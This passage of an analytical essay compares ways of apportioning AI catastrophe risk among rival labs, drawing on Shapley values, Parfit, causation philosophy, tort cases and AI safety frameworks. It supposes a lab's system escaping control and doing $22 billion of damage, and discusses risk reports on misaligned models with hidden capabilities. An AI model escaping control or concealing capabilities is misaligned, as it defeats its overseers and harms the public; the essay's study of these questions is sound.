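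A reader replied by adding costs. Suppose a vaccine is worth 8 and each team costs 2. The expected gain after costs is 2 with one team, 2 with two teams and 1 with three. Each of the three teams then has a Shapley value of a third, which is positive, so all three would go ahead if they followed their Shapley values. The third team's counterfactual difference is −1, which correctly implies that it should stay out.

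If three labs all rely on a technique that has a 20% chance of a fatal flaw, each lab's Shapley value is 6.7%. The risk would still be 20% if one lab closed. Shapley values can divide the risk among the labs if all three are answerable for it together, but a lab that wants to know what its closure would achieve has to estimate the counterfactual difference.

### Parfit's miners

Parfit made this objection to shares in general long before effective altruists took up the Shapley value. The first of the mistakes he identifies in moral mathematics is the view that each person produces their share of the total benefit. He tests this view on two rescue missions.

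In one mission, it again takes four people on a platform to save a hundred trapped miners, and four are ready to do it. If a fifth person joins them, each person's share is twenty lives. She could instead go elsewhere and save ten people alone. If we count by shares, she should join the four, since twenty is more than ten, but then those ten people die needlessly.

In the other mission, only four people are available, and all four are needed to save the hundred lives. Each has a share of twenty-five lives, and one of them could instead save fifty people alone. Going by shares, he should leave, but then fifty more people die than if he had stayed.

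Parfit tries revising the view to also count a person's effect on everyone else's shares. When the fifth rescuer joins, she reduces the other four's shares from 25 to 20, a total reduction of 20 that cancels her own share. In the other mission, each rescuer's presence raises the other three's shares from nothing to 25, so each counts as saving 25 + 75 = 100 lives. The revised view gives the right advice, but it no longer divides the total, because each of the four counts as saving all hundred. Parfit concludes that a person should do whatever results in the most lives saved.

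The same revision turns the Shapley value back into the counterfactual difference. A's share is −3.1 points. B and C would have shares of 15 points each without A and have 12.6 each with A, so A lowers their shares by 4.9 points in total. Adding this change to A's own share gives −8 points, A's counterfactual difference. The revision works for any rule whose shares always add up to the total.

*Shapley Values II* (Sempere 2020) returns to Parfit's cases. The rule can handle them if the calculation includes the fifth rescuer's other option, so that any group too small to save the miners is worth ten lives when she is in it. Her Shapley value is then 28 lives if she leaves and 26 if she stays. But her choice changes only one number in the calculation, the total for all five people, and her value includes a fifth of that total. Comparing the totals alone would give her the same advice.

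*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) restates Parfit's objection with two people who together save two lives that neither could have saved alone. It argues that each should count two lives. An AI race could have the same structure. Suppose either of two labs would be perfectly safe alone, but both cut corners when they compete, which creates a 20% risk. Each lab's counterfactual difference is 20 percentage points, and its Shapley value is 10. A lab deciding whether to leave should use 20, because that is how much the risk would fall. The two differences add up to 40, which is a problem only if someone mistakes them for shares of the total risk.

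### When the last step isn't like the next

Counterfactual reasoning has its own typical mistake, which is to estimate the effect of the next step from the effect of the last one. Côté and Steuwer (2022) call this "myopic marginalism" in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* and accuse charity evaluators of it.

Suppose a farmer wants to move a lump of hardened magma that takes two people to lift. One worker alone can't move it. If the farmer expects each new worker to achieve as little as the one before, she never hires anyone, and the lump stays in the field. The Shapley value gives each of the two workers half the credit, because each is equally likely to be the second to arrive, which is when lifting becomes possible.

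Côté and Steuwer are more interested in harmful customs that people follow only because everyone else does. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. The first families to stop were probably worse off for it, but the family that brought the number to the tipping point had an enormous effect. A charity that campaigns against such a custom could for years look useless by the usual calculations.

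The effect of one AI company's safety work on the total risk can depend on what other companies do. Suppose a failure at either of two companies would cause a catastrophe, the failures are independent, and each company cuts its chance of failure from 90% to 10%. The first cut lowers the total risk by 8 points, from 99% to 91%, and the second lowers it by 72 points, to 19%. An observer who saw only the first cut might wrongly conclude that caution does little. The Shapley value averages each company's contribution over both possible orders, which gives each company credit for 40 of the 80 points.

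However, the paper argues that the Shapley value doesn't solve the practical problem. The farmer could use it because she knew that two people were enough to lift the lump. With a custom, nobody knows in advance how many people have to stop following it before it ends, so nobody can work out what each hypothetical group would achieve. The paper concludes that evaluators should admit that they can't rank charities as finely as they would like. Estimates of what any subset of AI labs would do are hardly better, and a Shapley value given to one decimal place can suggest more precision than those estimates support.

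### Who is on the list

A rule of division also needs a list of parties, and the shares depend on that list. Sempere gives an example in which an Indian state spends money on vaccination and a small charity sends people reminders, which lead to another 500,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as one party, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten agencies, each necessary for the extra vaccinations, the charity's value falls to about 45,000.

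Similarly, if two of the three labs that share a flawed technique merge, their combined share falls from 13.3% to 10%, even if their systems stay the same.

Adding a supplier to the list has an even larger effect. Sempere considers a job with three equally good applicants, any of whom would produce 100 units of value if hired. The organisation offering the job gets 75 units and each applicant gets 8.33, because the applicants could replace one another but nobody could replace the organisation. Now suppose that the three labs all need chips from one manufacturer. If the manufacturer is included, its share is 15 of the 20 points of risk, and each lab's share falls from 6.7 points to 1.7.

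Choosing the list therefore partly means deciding who should answer for the risk. In a later essay, Sempere outlines an impossibility theorem for ways of attributing value, similar to Arrow's theorem about voting systems, and accepts that every rule will be unsatisfactory in some way.

### Does causation come in degrees?

Philosophers disagree about whether a share can measure how much of a harm someone caused. People often talk as if it can. If one company puts 80% of the pollution into a river and another puts in 20%, it seems obvious that the first did more to cause the damage.

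The philosopher Carolina Sartorio thinks that causal contributions don't come in degrees. In *More of a Cause?* (2020), she calls the appearance that they do an illusion, and in a short account, *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, she explains why with the example of a bean dish. The cook uses black beans as the main ingredient, but any other beans would have done. She also uses a little cilantro, which nothing else could replace. The beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish, and the cilantro comes closer to being necessary. Sartorio argues that there is no principled way to decide which contributed more, so the question has no answer.

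The three labs and their chip manufacturer are a close parallel. Any one lab, given chips, is enough to create the full 20% risk, but no lab is necessary. The manufacturer is necessary but creates no risk without a lab. The Shapley value does give an answer, by averaging what a party adds when it joins early, which is close to sufficiency, and what it adds when it joins late, which is close to necessity. With two parties, it gives these considerations equal weight, and someone who agrees with Sartorio will want to know why.

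There are other ways to average. In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees argue that the NESS test makes degrees of causation clear and even measurable. Their preferred measure generalises the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to measure voting power. The ordinary index gives equal weight to every *group* that a party could join, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every *order* of joining. Applying the index to A, B and C and scaling the results to add up to 22 gives A −7.3 points instead of −3.1, and B and C 14.6 each. The facts of the race give no reason to prefer either set of figures.

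Alex Kaiserman's intermediate view is that several events cause an outcome together, much as several people surround a tree. It makes no sense to say that one person surrounded the tree more than another, but one could have contributed more to surrounding it. The question is then how to measure contributions, and Sartorio's puzzle about beans and cilantro applies to those too.

Goh's *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees* (2023) replies directly to Sartorio, and Demirtas's *Causation comes in degrees* (2021) also defends degrees. The newest defence, *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026), relies largely on psychology. In one set of experiments, people judged businesses that had dumped waste. The more businesses there were, the less of a cause people considered each one, but they were no less confident in their answers. Some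 were completely sure that a business was a weak cause, so they weren't just expressing doubt about whether it was a cause at all. Illari and colleagues accept that different measures of degree conflict, but say that a measure doesn't have to be the only one to be useful to scientists who must choose among many causes.

The own-system probability avoids this dispute because it is a degree of probability, which makes sense even if a system either causes the catastrophe or doesn't. A lab's Shapley value is harder to interpret as a probability unless the failures are independent and occur in a random order. Otherwise, it is better to treat it as a way of dividing the total risk among the labs.

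Sartorio's question comes from the ethics of war. Some theorists hold that civilians who support an unjust war aren't liable to attack because they contribute so little to it. If contributions have no size, this argument fails, and anyone who wants to protect civilians needs a different one. An AI company that asks for leniency because it is only a small cause of a large danger also assumes that contributions have sizes.

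Even if causes differ in size, moral responsibility may not differ in the same way. Illari and colleagues agree with Sartorio that degrees of causation can't determine degrees of moral responsibility, and cite the philosopher Sara Bernstein's survey of reasons for doubting the connection. Victor Tadros, who writes on the ethics of defensive harm, is also largely sceptical that the size of someone's contribution to a threat makes much difference to what harm they are liable to suffer. In the river case, suppose the larger company has a permit and believes its waste is harmless, while the smaller one dumps at night because it knows its waste is poisonous. Most people would blame the smaller company more, whichever rule they used to divide the pollution.

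## How have courts counted one party's part in a harm with several possible causes?

Judges have to decide who pays and how much, so they can't leave these disputes open. They have used versions of all three measures, and some of the best-known changes to the law came when the ordinary rule would have left an innocent victim without compensation.

The ordinary rule is the but-for test. In the House of Lords' *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), Lord Hoffmann explains that an English claimant must show that the harm more likely than not depended on what the defendant did. It isn't enough that the defendant made the harm more likely and may have caused it.

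This is in effect the counterfactual difference, measured after the event and rounded to all or nothing. A defendant pays for the whole harm if there is a 51% chance that it would not have happened without his conduct, and nothing if the chance is 49%.

The test clears both of Parfit's shooters, and it also clears everyone when only one of several people did the damage and nobody can tell which. Suppose that in the race between labs A, B and C, the winner's system escapes control and does $22 billion of damage before people stop it, and nobody can trace the system to its maker. The own-system probabilities were 4% for A and 9% each for B and C, so there is an 18% chance (4/22) that the system was A's and a 41% chance for each of the others. No lab reaches 50%, so the victims can't collect from any of them.

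### Two hunters and two hundred drug companies

The Supreme Court of California faced this problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Summers was hunting quail with two other men in November 1945 when a bird flew up between him and them. Both men fired towards him from 75 yards, and he was hit in the eye and the lip. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Summers v. Tice*, the two men had the same type of shotgun and the same size of shot, so nobody could tell whose pellet had damaged his eye.

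Each hunter had about a 50% chance of being the cause, just short of what the but-for test requires. The court held each man liable for the whole injury unless he could prove he hadn't caused it. Their liability was joint and several, so Summers could collect the full amount from either man, but only once. The court thought it unfair for two careless people to escape liability because their victim couldn't say which one had hit him.

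This rule doesn't divide the harm between the hunters. If a court applied it to the labs, the victims could collect all $22 billion from A, despite the 82% chance that A's system played no part in the damage.

The same court refused to go that far in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages but that could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and by the time Sindell fell ill nobody could find out which one had supplied her mother. The appeal involved only five of them, so the company responsible might not have been in court, whereas the hunter who shot Summers certainly was.

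So the court measured each company's chance of having supplied the drug by its share of the market. If Sindell sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would pay its market share of her damages unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it didn't make DES until after Sindell was born.

The court expected each company's liability to roughly equal the harm done by its own pills. Suppose 1,000 women each suffer $1 million of damage. A company with 10% of the market pays each of them $100,000, or $100 million in total, which is about the harm to the 100 women whose mothers took its pills. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay a particular woman even though it very probably played no part in her injury. That is true, but over many cases a company's overpayments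 to some women and underpayments to others largely cancel.

These errors wouldn't cancel out in a single AI catastrophe. A company with a 10% share would have caused either all of the harm or none of it, so charging it a tenth of the damages would be wrong in both cases.

Dividing liability by market share also worked in *Sindell* because every company's pills were equally dangerous. AI systems differ in how dangerous they are. If the labs' market shares match their chances of coming first, lab A pays the most even though it is the most careful.

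Sindell also argued that the companies had acted together, since they relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing. The court replied that manufacturers commonly do this, and that counting it as acting together would make almost any company liable for the defects of its whole industry. AI labs that copy a flawed safety technique from one another could make the same argument.

### Asbestos and the creation of risk

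Asbestos dust causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after the victim breathes the dust. More dust makes the disease more likely, but probably doesn't make it worse. Lord Hoffmann compares exposure to spinning a roulette wheel, where more spins make a given number more likely to come up.

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002), the House of Lords considered claimants who had breathed asbestos at more than one workplace and developed mesothelioma. Scientists couldn't determine which exposure had caused the disease. The judges let each claimant sue any employer who had wrongfully exposed him to a significant amount of asbestos, because that employer had materially increased his risk. Lord Bingham pointed out that under the ordinary but-for test, an employer could escape every mesothelioma claim by hiring only people whom others had already exposed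 to too much asbestos. An AI developer judged by how much difference its own participation makes to the risk would have a similar reason to join a field of reckless rivals.

*Fairchild* left open how much each employer owed. In *Barker*, a man had three exposures: six weeks with one employer, about six months with another, and several short periods as a self-employed plasterer, when he hadn't taken proper care for his own safety. The first employer was insolvent. The second, which had become Corus, argued that it should pay only for the part of the risk it had created.

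CMS's *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims* reports that the judges agreed by four to one. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if employers are liable because they created a risk, the risk is the damage they did. A cancer is indivisible, but "chances are infinitely divisible", as when people hold different numbers of raffle tickets. Each employer therefore owed a share of the damages equal to its share of the total risk.

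This is the closest that any of these courts came to the own-system probability, or more exactly to the causal share that follows from it. Here is what each rule would mean for the three labs, in billions of dollars:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Summers*: each liable for the whole | up to 22 | up to 22 | up to 22 |
| *Sindell*: share of the market | 8.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
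| *Barker*: share of the risk | 4 | 9 | 9 |

The choice between the last three rules matters most when a defendant can't pay. If C is bankrupt, the victims still get $22 billion under *Summers*, but only $13 billion under *Barker*. In one of the cases that the House of Lords decided with *Barker*, two insolvent employers accounted for 83% of a Mr Patterson's time around asbestos. His family could recover only about a sixth of the damages from his other two employers.

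Parliament reversed this result for mesothelioma within three months. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, as the UK Supreme Court has since explained, everyone who wrongfully exposed the victim to a significant quantity of asbestos is jointly and severally liable. Parliament had to decide whether victims or solvent employers should bear the loss when other employers were bankrupt. Measuring each employer's contribution doesn't settle that question, so Parliament could reverse the result without finding fault with Lord Hoffmann's arithmetic.

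Lord Hoffmann thought the other sources of risk could be wrongful, natural or the victim's own fault, as long as they worked in the same way. In an earlier case, a hospital negligently gave a premature baby too much oxygen, and the baby developed an eye disease that four other conditions could also have caused. The hospital's negligence wasn't enough to make it liable. A court might apply the asbestos rule to two labs whose systems could each have escaped control and done the same kind of damage. It would be less likely to apply it to an epidemic that might have come from an AI-designed virus or from a bat.

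### Greenhouse gases

Climate change has far more contributors than the harms in these cases. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, owns a house below a lake fed by a melting glacier. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German power company, for part of the cost of protecting the house from a flood. He asked for roughly €17,000, based on an estimate that RWE had produced 0.47% of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions. By the time of the judgment, the estimate had fallen to 0.38%.

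The regional court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, it ruled that RWE hadn't caused the danger because the flood risk would remain without its emissions. But in May 2025 the higher court in Hamm held that RWE's emissions were a necessary condition of the danger, whatever others had contributed. The two courts seem to differ over how to describe the harm, since without RWE's emissions there would still be a flood risk, but a slightly smaller one.

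RWE also argued that its 0.38% share was too small to matter. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains that the court responded by comparing RWE with other emitters instead of with total emissions. One study ranks RWE as the 42nd largest emitter. RWE's power stations were legal and had permits, but this didn't help its case, because a state permit doesn't oblige a neighbour to put up with a danger to his property.

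Lliuya nevertheless lost on the facts. The court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house in the next thirty years at about 1%, and the judges considered this too low to count as an imminent threat. His side wanted to multiply the figure by two to four to allow for further warming, but the court said the result would still be below 5% and too low.

The court compared the total flood risk with its threshold and considered RWE's contribution separately. The total risk was 1%, and RWE's share was 0.38% of that, or a risk of about one in 26,000. If the court had applied the threshold to RWE's share alone, no emitter could have lost such a case, even if the flood were certain. Under the court's approach, a toaster manufacturer still wouldn't be liable for a danger it has nothing to do with, because a defendant must also have contributed significantly.

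Schirmer (2025), in *Climate Liability after Lliuya v RWE*, notes that a neighbour of Lliuya's living closer to the lake might have won. He argues that major emitters should pay in proportion to their contribution, as Lliuya asked. Four people from the Indonesian island of Pari are suing the Swiss cement company Holcim on a similar basis, for a share of 0.42%.

These shares are easier to defend than any share of AI risk. If the damage grows in proportion to total emissions, removing an emitter responsible for 0.38% reduces it by 0.38%, regardless of the order in which the emitters started. If nobody else takes over its emissions, the counterfactual difference, the emitter's own contribution and the Shapley value are equal. These measures differ for AI labs because one system can make another's failure irrelevant, or prevent it. However, Paul Hastings' *RWE case establishes legal precedent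 for corporate climate accountability worldwide* quotes the Hamm court's remark that a defendant's share "is constantly changing" and would need adjusting.

### Would others have emitted anyway?

The condition that nobody else takes over the emissions is the replacement problem again, and Dutch courts have dealt with it twice.

In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the state cut the country's emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The state had argued that Dutch emissions were a tiny part of the total and that other countries would keep emitting regardless. The judges replied that each country is responsible for its own part, and that "no reduction is negligible", since the world can emit only a limited amount more before warming becomes dangerous and every cut leaves more of that amount unused.

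The second half of that answer, about the difference a cut would make, works against the objection that others will emit too, because a cut still helps if others emit what they would have emitted anyway. It works less well against the objection that others will emit more in response.

Shell had some success with the second argument. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered it to reduce its emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel, by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It accepted that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but found no basis for setting a particular percentage. It also doubted that a target for customers' emissions would achieve anything, because Shell could meet it by no longer reselling other producers' fuel, and other traders would then sell the same fuel.

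So the possibility of replacement counted against the order but did not cancel Shell's duty. The court was also stricter about producing fuel than about reselling it, and said that Shell's planned investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty. In AI, reselling access to another developer's model differs in a similar way from training a more powerful model than anyone has yet built. A reseller's customers can easily go elsewhere. If the company training the new model stops, its rivals would have to build the model themselves, which may take time or not happen.

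Milieudefensie, the environmental group that sued Shell, has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court because it considers a duty without a target too weak, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). Shell's lawyer told the judges in May 2026 that restricting the supply of individual companies is "at the very best, ineffective", as Alliance News' *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) reports. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expects a judgment in the middle of 2027. It also reports that Germany's highest civil court declined in May 2026 to impose climate duties on BMW and Mercedes-Benz. Judges may therefore be more willing to discuss a company's share of a past harm than to tell it how much to cut.

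### Applying these rules to AI

Most of these rules divide a harm that has already happened. *Barker* treats risk as the damage, but a worker who breathed asbestos and stayed healthy couldn't have claimed for the risk alone. A year earlier, the House of Lords had narrowly refused to compensate a patient for the added chance of an early death that a late diagnosis had caused, partly because the same principle would have applied to all medical negligence.

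After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to pay damages. Even a much smaller disaster could cost more than a company owns, and a company that expects to go bankrupt either way has little reason to care whether it would owe 18% of the damages or all of them. Joint liability would protect the victims only up to the value of the surviving companies' assets.

Lliuya's claim is a better model for extinction risk because he wanted money for protection *before* a flood. A government could likewise charge AI companies for safety research or for monitoring dangerous systems, and divide the cost among them according to a stated measure of the risk each creates. But it would need a lower threshold than the Hamm court's, because few people would tolerate a 1% chance of everyone dying, even if a 1% chance of a flood reaching one house over thirty years may be tolerable.

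Recent AI liability rules do little to settle how rival developers should share responsibility for a harm. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, covers software, including AI, and makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable. But it has no market-share rule for cases where nobody knows whose system did the damage. The European Commission dropped its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025.

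California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by saying that the AI acted autonomously. The company can still present evidence that someone else was at fault, and the law has no formula for dividing the blame.

Lawsuits over AI have so far mostly concerned one system and the companies behind it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide go ahead against both Character Technologies, whose chatbot the teenager had used, and Google, which his mother accused of helping to build it. Both companies were sued over the same product, as a car maker and its parts supplier might be. Someone who was harmed by one of two competing labs' systems but couldn't tell which would have to persuade a court to extend the rule about the hunters or one of the later rules based on it.

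## How do AI companies count their own contribution?

AI companies have to count risk before anything goes wrong, and several have published safety frameworks for doing so. These frameworks specify which dangerous abilities a company tests its models for and which safeguards it will use if it finds them. They distinguish *absolute risk*, the risk a company's own systems pose regardless of what others do, from *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds to a stated baseline.

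Absolute risk is close but not identical to the own-system probability, and the same is true of marginal risk and the counterfactual difference. A system with a 10% chance of going fatally wrong has an absolute risk of 10% even if a rival's system might destroy the world first, but the own-system probability excludes cases where the rival's system does so first. When a company includes competitors in its baseline for marginal risk, it usually treats their behaviour as fixed, whereas the counterfactual difference accounts for their reactions.

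### Anthropic's old promise

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause if its models were about to become more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The policy had an exception from the start, and *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces how it grew. In the first version, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only after consulting governments.

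In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

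Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, removed the implied promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a lightly edited update from April, explains that the company had previously committed to keeping the absolute risk of its models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. (This is true of the main text but ignores the exception.) Anthropic now argues that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", because if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

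This is the replacement argument in its strongest form. Anthropic claims that the world could be more dangerous if it stopped, in which case its counterfactual difference would be negative, like lab A's. The old exception rested on a weaker claim, that Anthropic would add only a little risk. A company that adds a little risk still makes the world more dangerous, so it needs some benefit to set against the harm.

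### The present clauses

In a footnote to the new policy, Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from its own systems are "relatively lower" in view of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Under this definition, Alder can't treat Birch's risk as unavoidable if Birch is racing only because Alder is. The definition also gives no formula or limit, so "relatively lower" could mean a small counterfactual difference or merely a small share of a large total.

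Anthropic does make it harder for itself to use such an argument without disclosing it. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and promises to say in it when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution is limited.

The company must report more if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies even partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, describe any benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

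The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, normally approve the report, then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors. If marginal risk plays a *major* role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a later GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, describes even partial reliance on marginal risk as enough to require the board's approval, but the policy requires it only when that role is major. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgement calls about what the policy means, and so can influence whether a decision needs approval beyond their own and the chief executive's.

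None of these clauses caps the risk. Anthropic could report that its models pose a high absolute risk, argue that others pose as much, get its board's approval, and release the models.

Anthropic has revised the policy since April. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and version 3.3, from 26 May, mainly revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). In its notes on the two versions, Anthropic mentions no change to the clauses on marginal risk.

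Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the absolute risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, one of the main dangers the company tracks, is low. The argument rests on eight claims, all about Anthropic's own models and precautions. They include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably stop most of the rest. Anthropic therefore does not seem to have needed a marginal argument for this danger. This doesn't show how it reasons about other dangers, such as biological weapons, where a rival's model is a more obvious comparison.

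### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic still has some promises to delay, but they depend on what its competitors are doing. The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can or until it loses its lead |
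| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Several companies are close together and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

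The last row is not in Anthropic's list. It covers the situation the other rows leave out, which is usually what people who fear an AI race have in mind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises don't cover.

The first promise may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share prospectus from 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress, judging by the models it expects to build. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably doesn't meet the threshold. So Anthropic may "soon" have a highly capable model, but the promise applies only if it also has clear evidence that nobody else will. Amodei says leading American companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*), so the promise probably doesn't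 bind Anthropic now. The company still postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards.

Under Version 3, Anthropic also no longer has to maintain strong safeguards when nobody knows how careful its competitors are. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them only if competitors fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

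This affects future safeguards more than present ones. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against people who want help with biological or chemical weapons, whatever other developers do. It no longer promises to reach, on its own, the security level that would stop a hostile state from stealing its models, and instead recommends that level for the whole industry.

### Karnofsky's defence

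Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defended it in a blog post. Williams and Freund quote the post, in which he calls the move away from implied unilateral pauses "the biggest change". He says that Anthropic had to work very hard to develop its current safeguards, and that the highest security standards aren't possible yet. If so, a company that promised to pause until it met those standards would be committing to stop for an unknown time, while its rivals had made no such promise.

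An alternative is a law that binds everyone, but Karnofsky thinks that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". If he is right, either Anthropic stops while others continue, or they all continue. As with lab A, it is better for Anthropic to continue only if it is more careful than its rivals and doesn't make them hurry too much.

The new policy's defenders also say that the old one discouraged honesty, because Anthropic faced expensive safeguards or a pause if it admitted that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund extend this argument to the old policy's exception. They say a company that wanted to use the exception to avoid pausing would be tempted to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They think dropping the promise openly was better than keeping one that Anthropic probably wouldn't have honoured.

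They at first disliked the change, and they still list several costs. A pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that it considered the danger serious, and might have pushed governments to act. A Risk Report that admits an unacceptable risk but justifies the release anyway would not have the same effect. Other companies that copied Anthropic's policy might now weaken theirs without adding any reports. And if Anthropic can't pause because of its rivals, it should be campaigning harder for regulation than it has been.

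*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes an October exchange with Amodei in which the critic Nathan Calvin listed version 3 among the reasons to doubt Anthropic. He objected that version 3 abandons the commitment to slow down or stop when the company can't give adequate assurance about risk.

Karnofsky's defence is more convincing as advice about lowering the total risk than as a reply to someone who thinks Anthropic is under a constraint, because Anthropic can't satisfy a constraint by pointing out that its rivals would break it too. Apart from its exception, the old policy worked like a constraint on Anthropic's own models, whatever happened to the total risk.

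### OpenAI and the others

OpenAI added a section called "marginal risk" to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It applies if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own, but only if it

- rigorously confirms that this has happened,
- judges that the change would "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm",
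- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to show this.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it works if there are only two companies. If Alder and Birch both adopted the clause, neither could use it to make its safeguards weaker than the other's. But if a third company, Cedar, has almost no safeguards, Alder and Birch can both weaken theirs until they are only slightly stronger than Cedar's, even if few people use Cedar's models.

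By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. The six were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Of these, only Anthropic and OpenAI explained why.

Google DeepMind said some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. It might relax the recommended security for a model whose capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. Microsoft considered how much a model helps a would-be attacker beyond existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon asked whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search. Those existing tools may or may not include other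 companies' models.

Meta's rule was the most extreme. A model reached its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This is the but-for test that the courts had to abandon in the case of the two hunters. If Alder's and Birch's models could each help a terrorist make the same weapon, the terrorist could use one if the other didn't exist. Neither model would then be critical, although either would be if it were the only one that could help.

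The companies' rules can also affect one another. Williams and colleagues note that Meta weighed a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release it, if it fell below the critical threshold, which might lead Meta to use fewer safeguards. If other companies then took Meta's models as their baseline, they could lower their own safeguards without claiming that their models had similar benefits.

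### When would the total risk stay the same?

Comparisons with a baseline are common and often sensible. Nobody knows the absolute probability of a catastrophe from a particular model, but a company can test whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model than without it. Williams and colleagues list several possible baselines: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model.

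Other industries also use marginal risk, but seldom with competitors as the baseline. A European transport principle requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. An airline would have trouble persuading a regulator to let it cut its safety measures on the grounds that another airline had killed more people. The closest precedent in the GovAI brief is in biology, where one more laboratory studying a virus that many others already study may add little risk. But those laboratories work under strict rules, and AI developers mostly don't.

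To use a competitor as the baseline, a company has to know how capable the competitor's model is and how good its safeguards are. Companies have trouble judging even their own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections without having established whether the model needed them. Companies know much less about their rivals, who may exaggerate what their models can do and keep their safeguards secret. Both make a rival look more dangerous than it is, which makes it easier for a company to justify lowering its own safeguards.

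Even with perfect information, the total risk stays the same only under certain conditions, which vary with the kind of danger. For deliberate misuse, the GovAI brief names three conditions. Would-be attackers must know that the riskier model exists, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. The first two are questionable, and the third is unlikely because one model may be good at a step where the other is weak.

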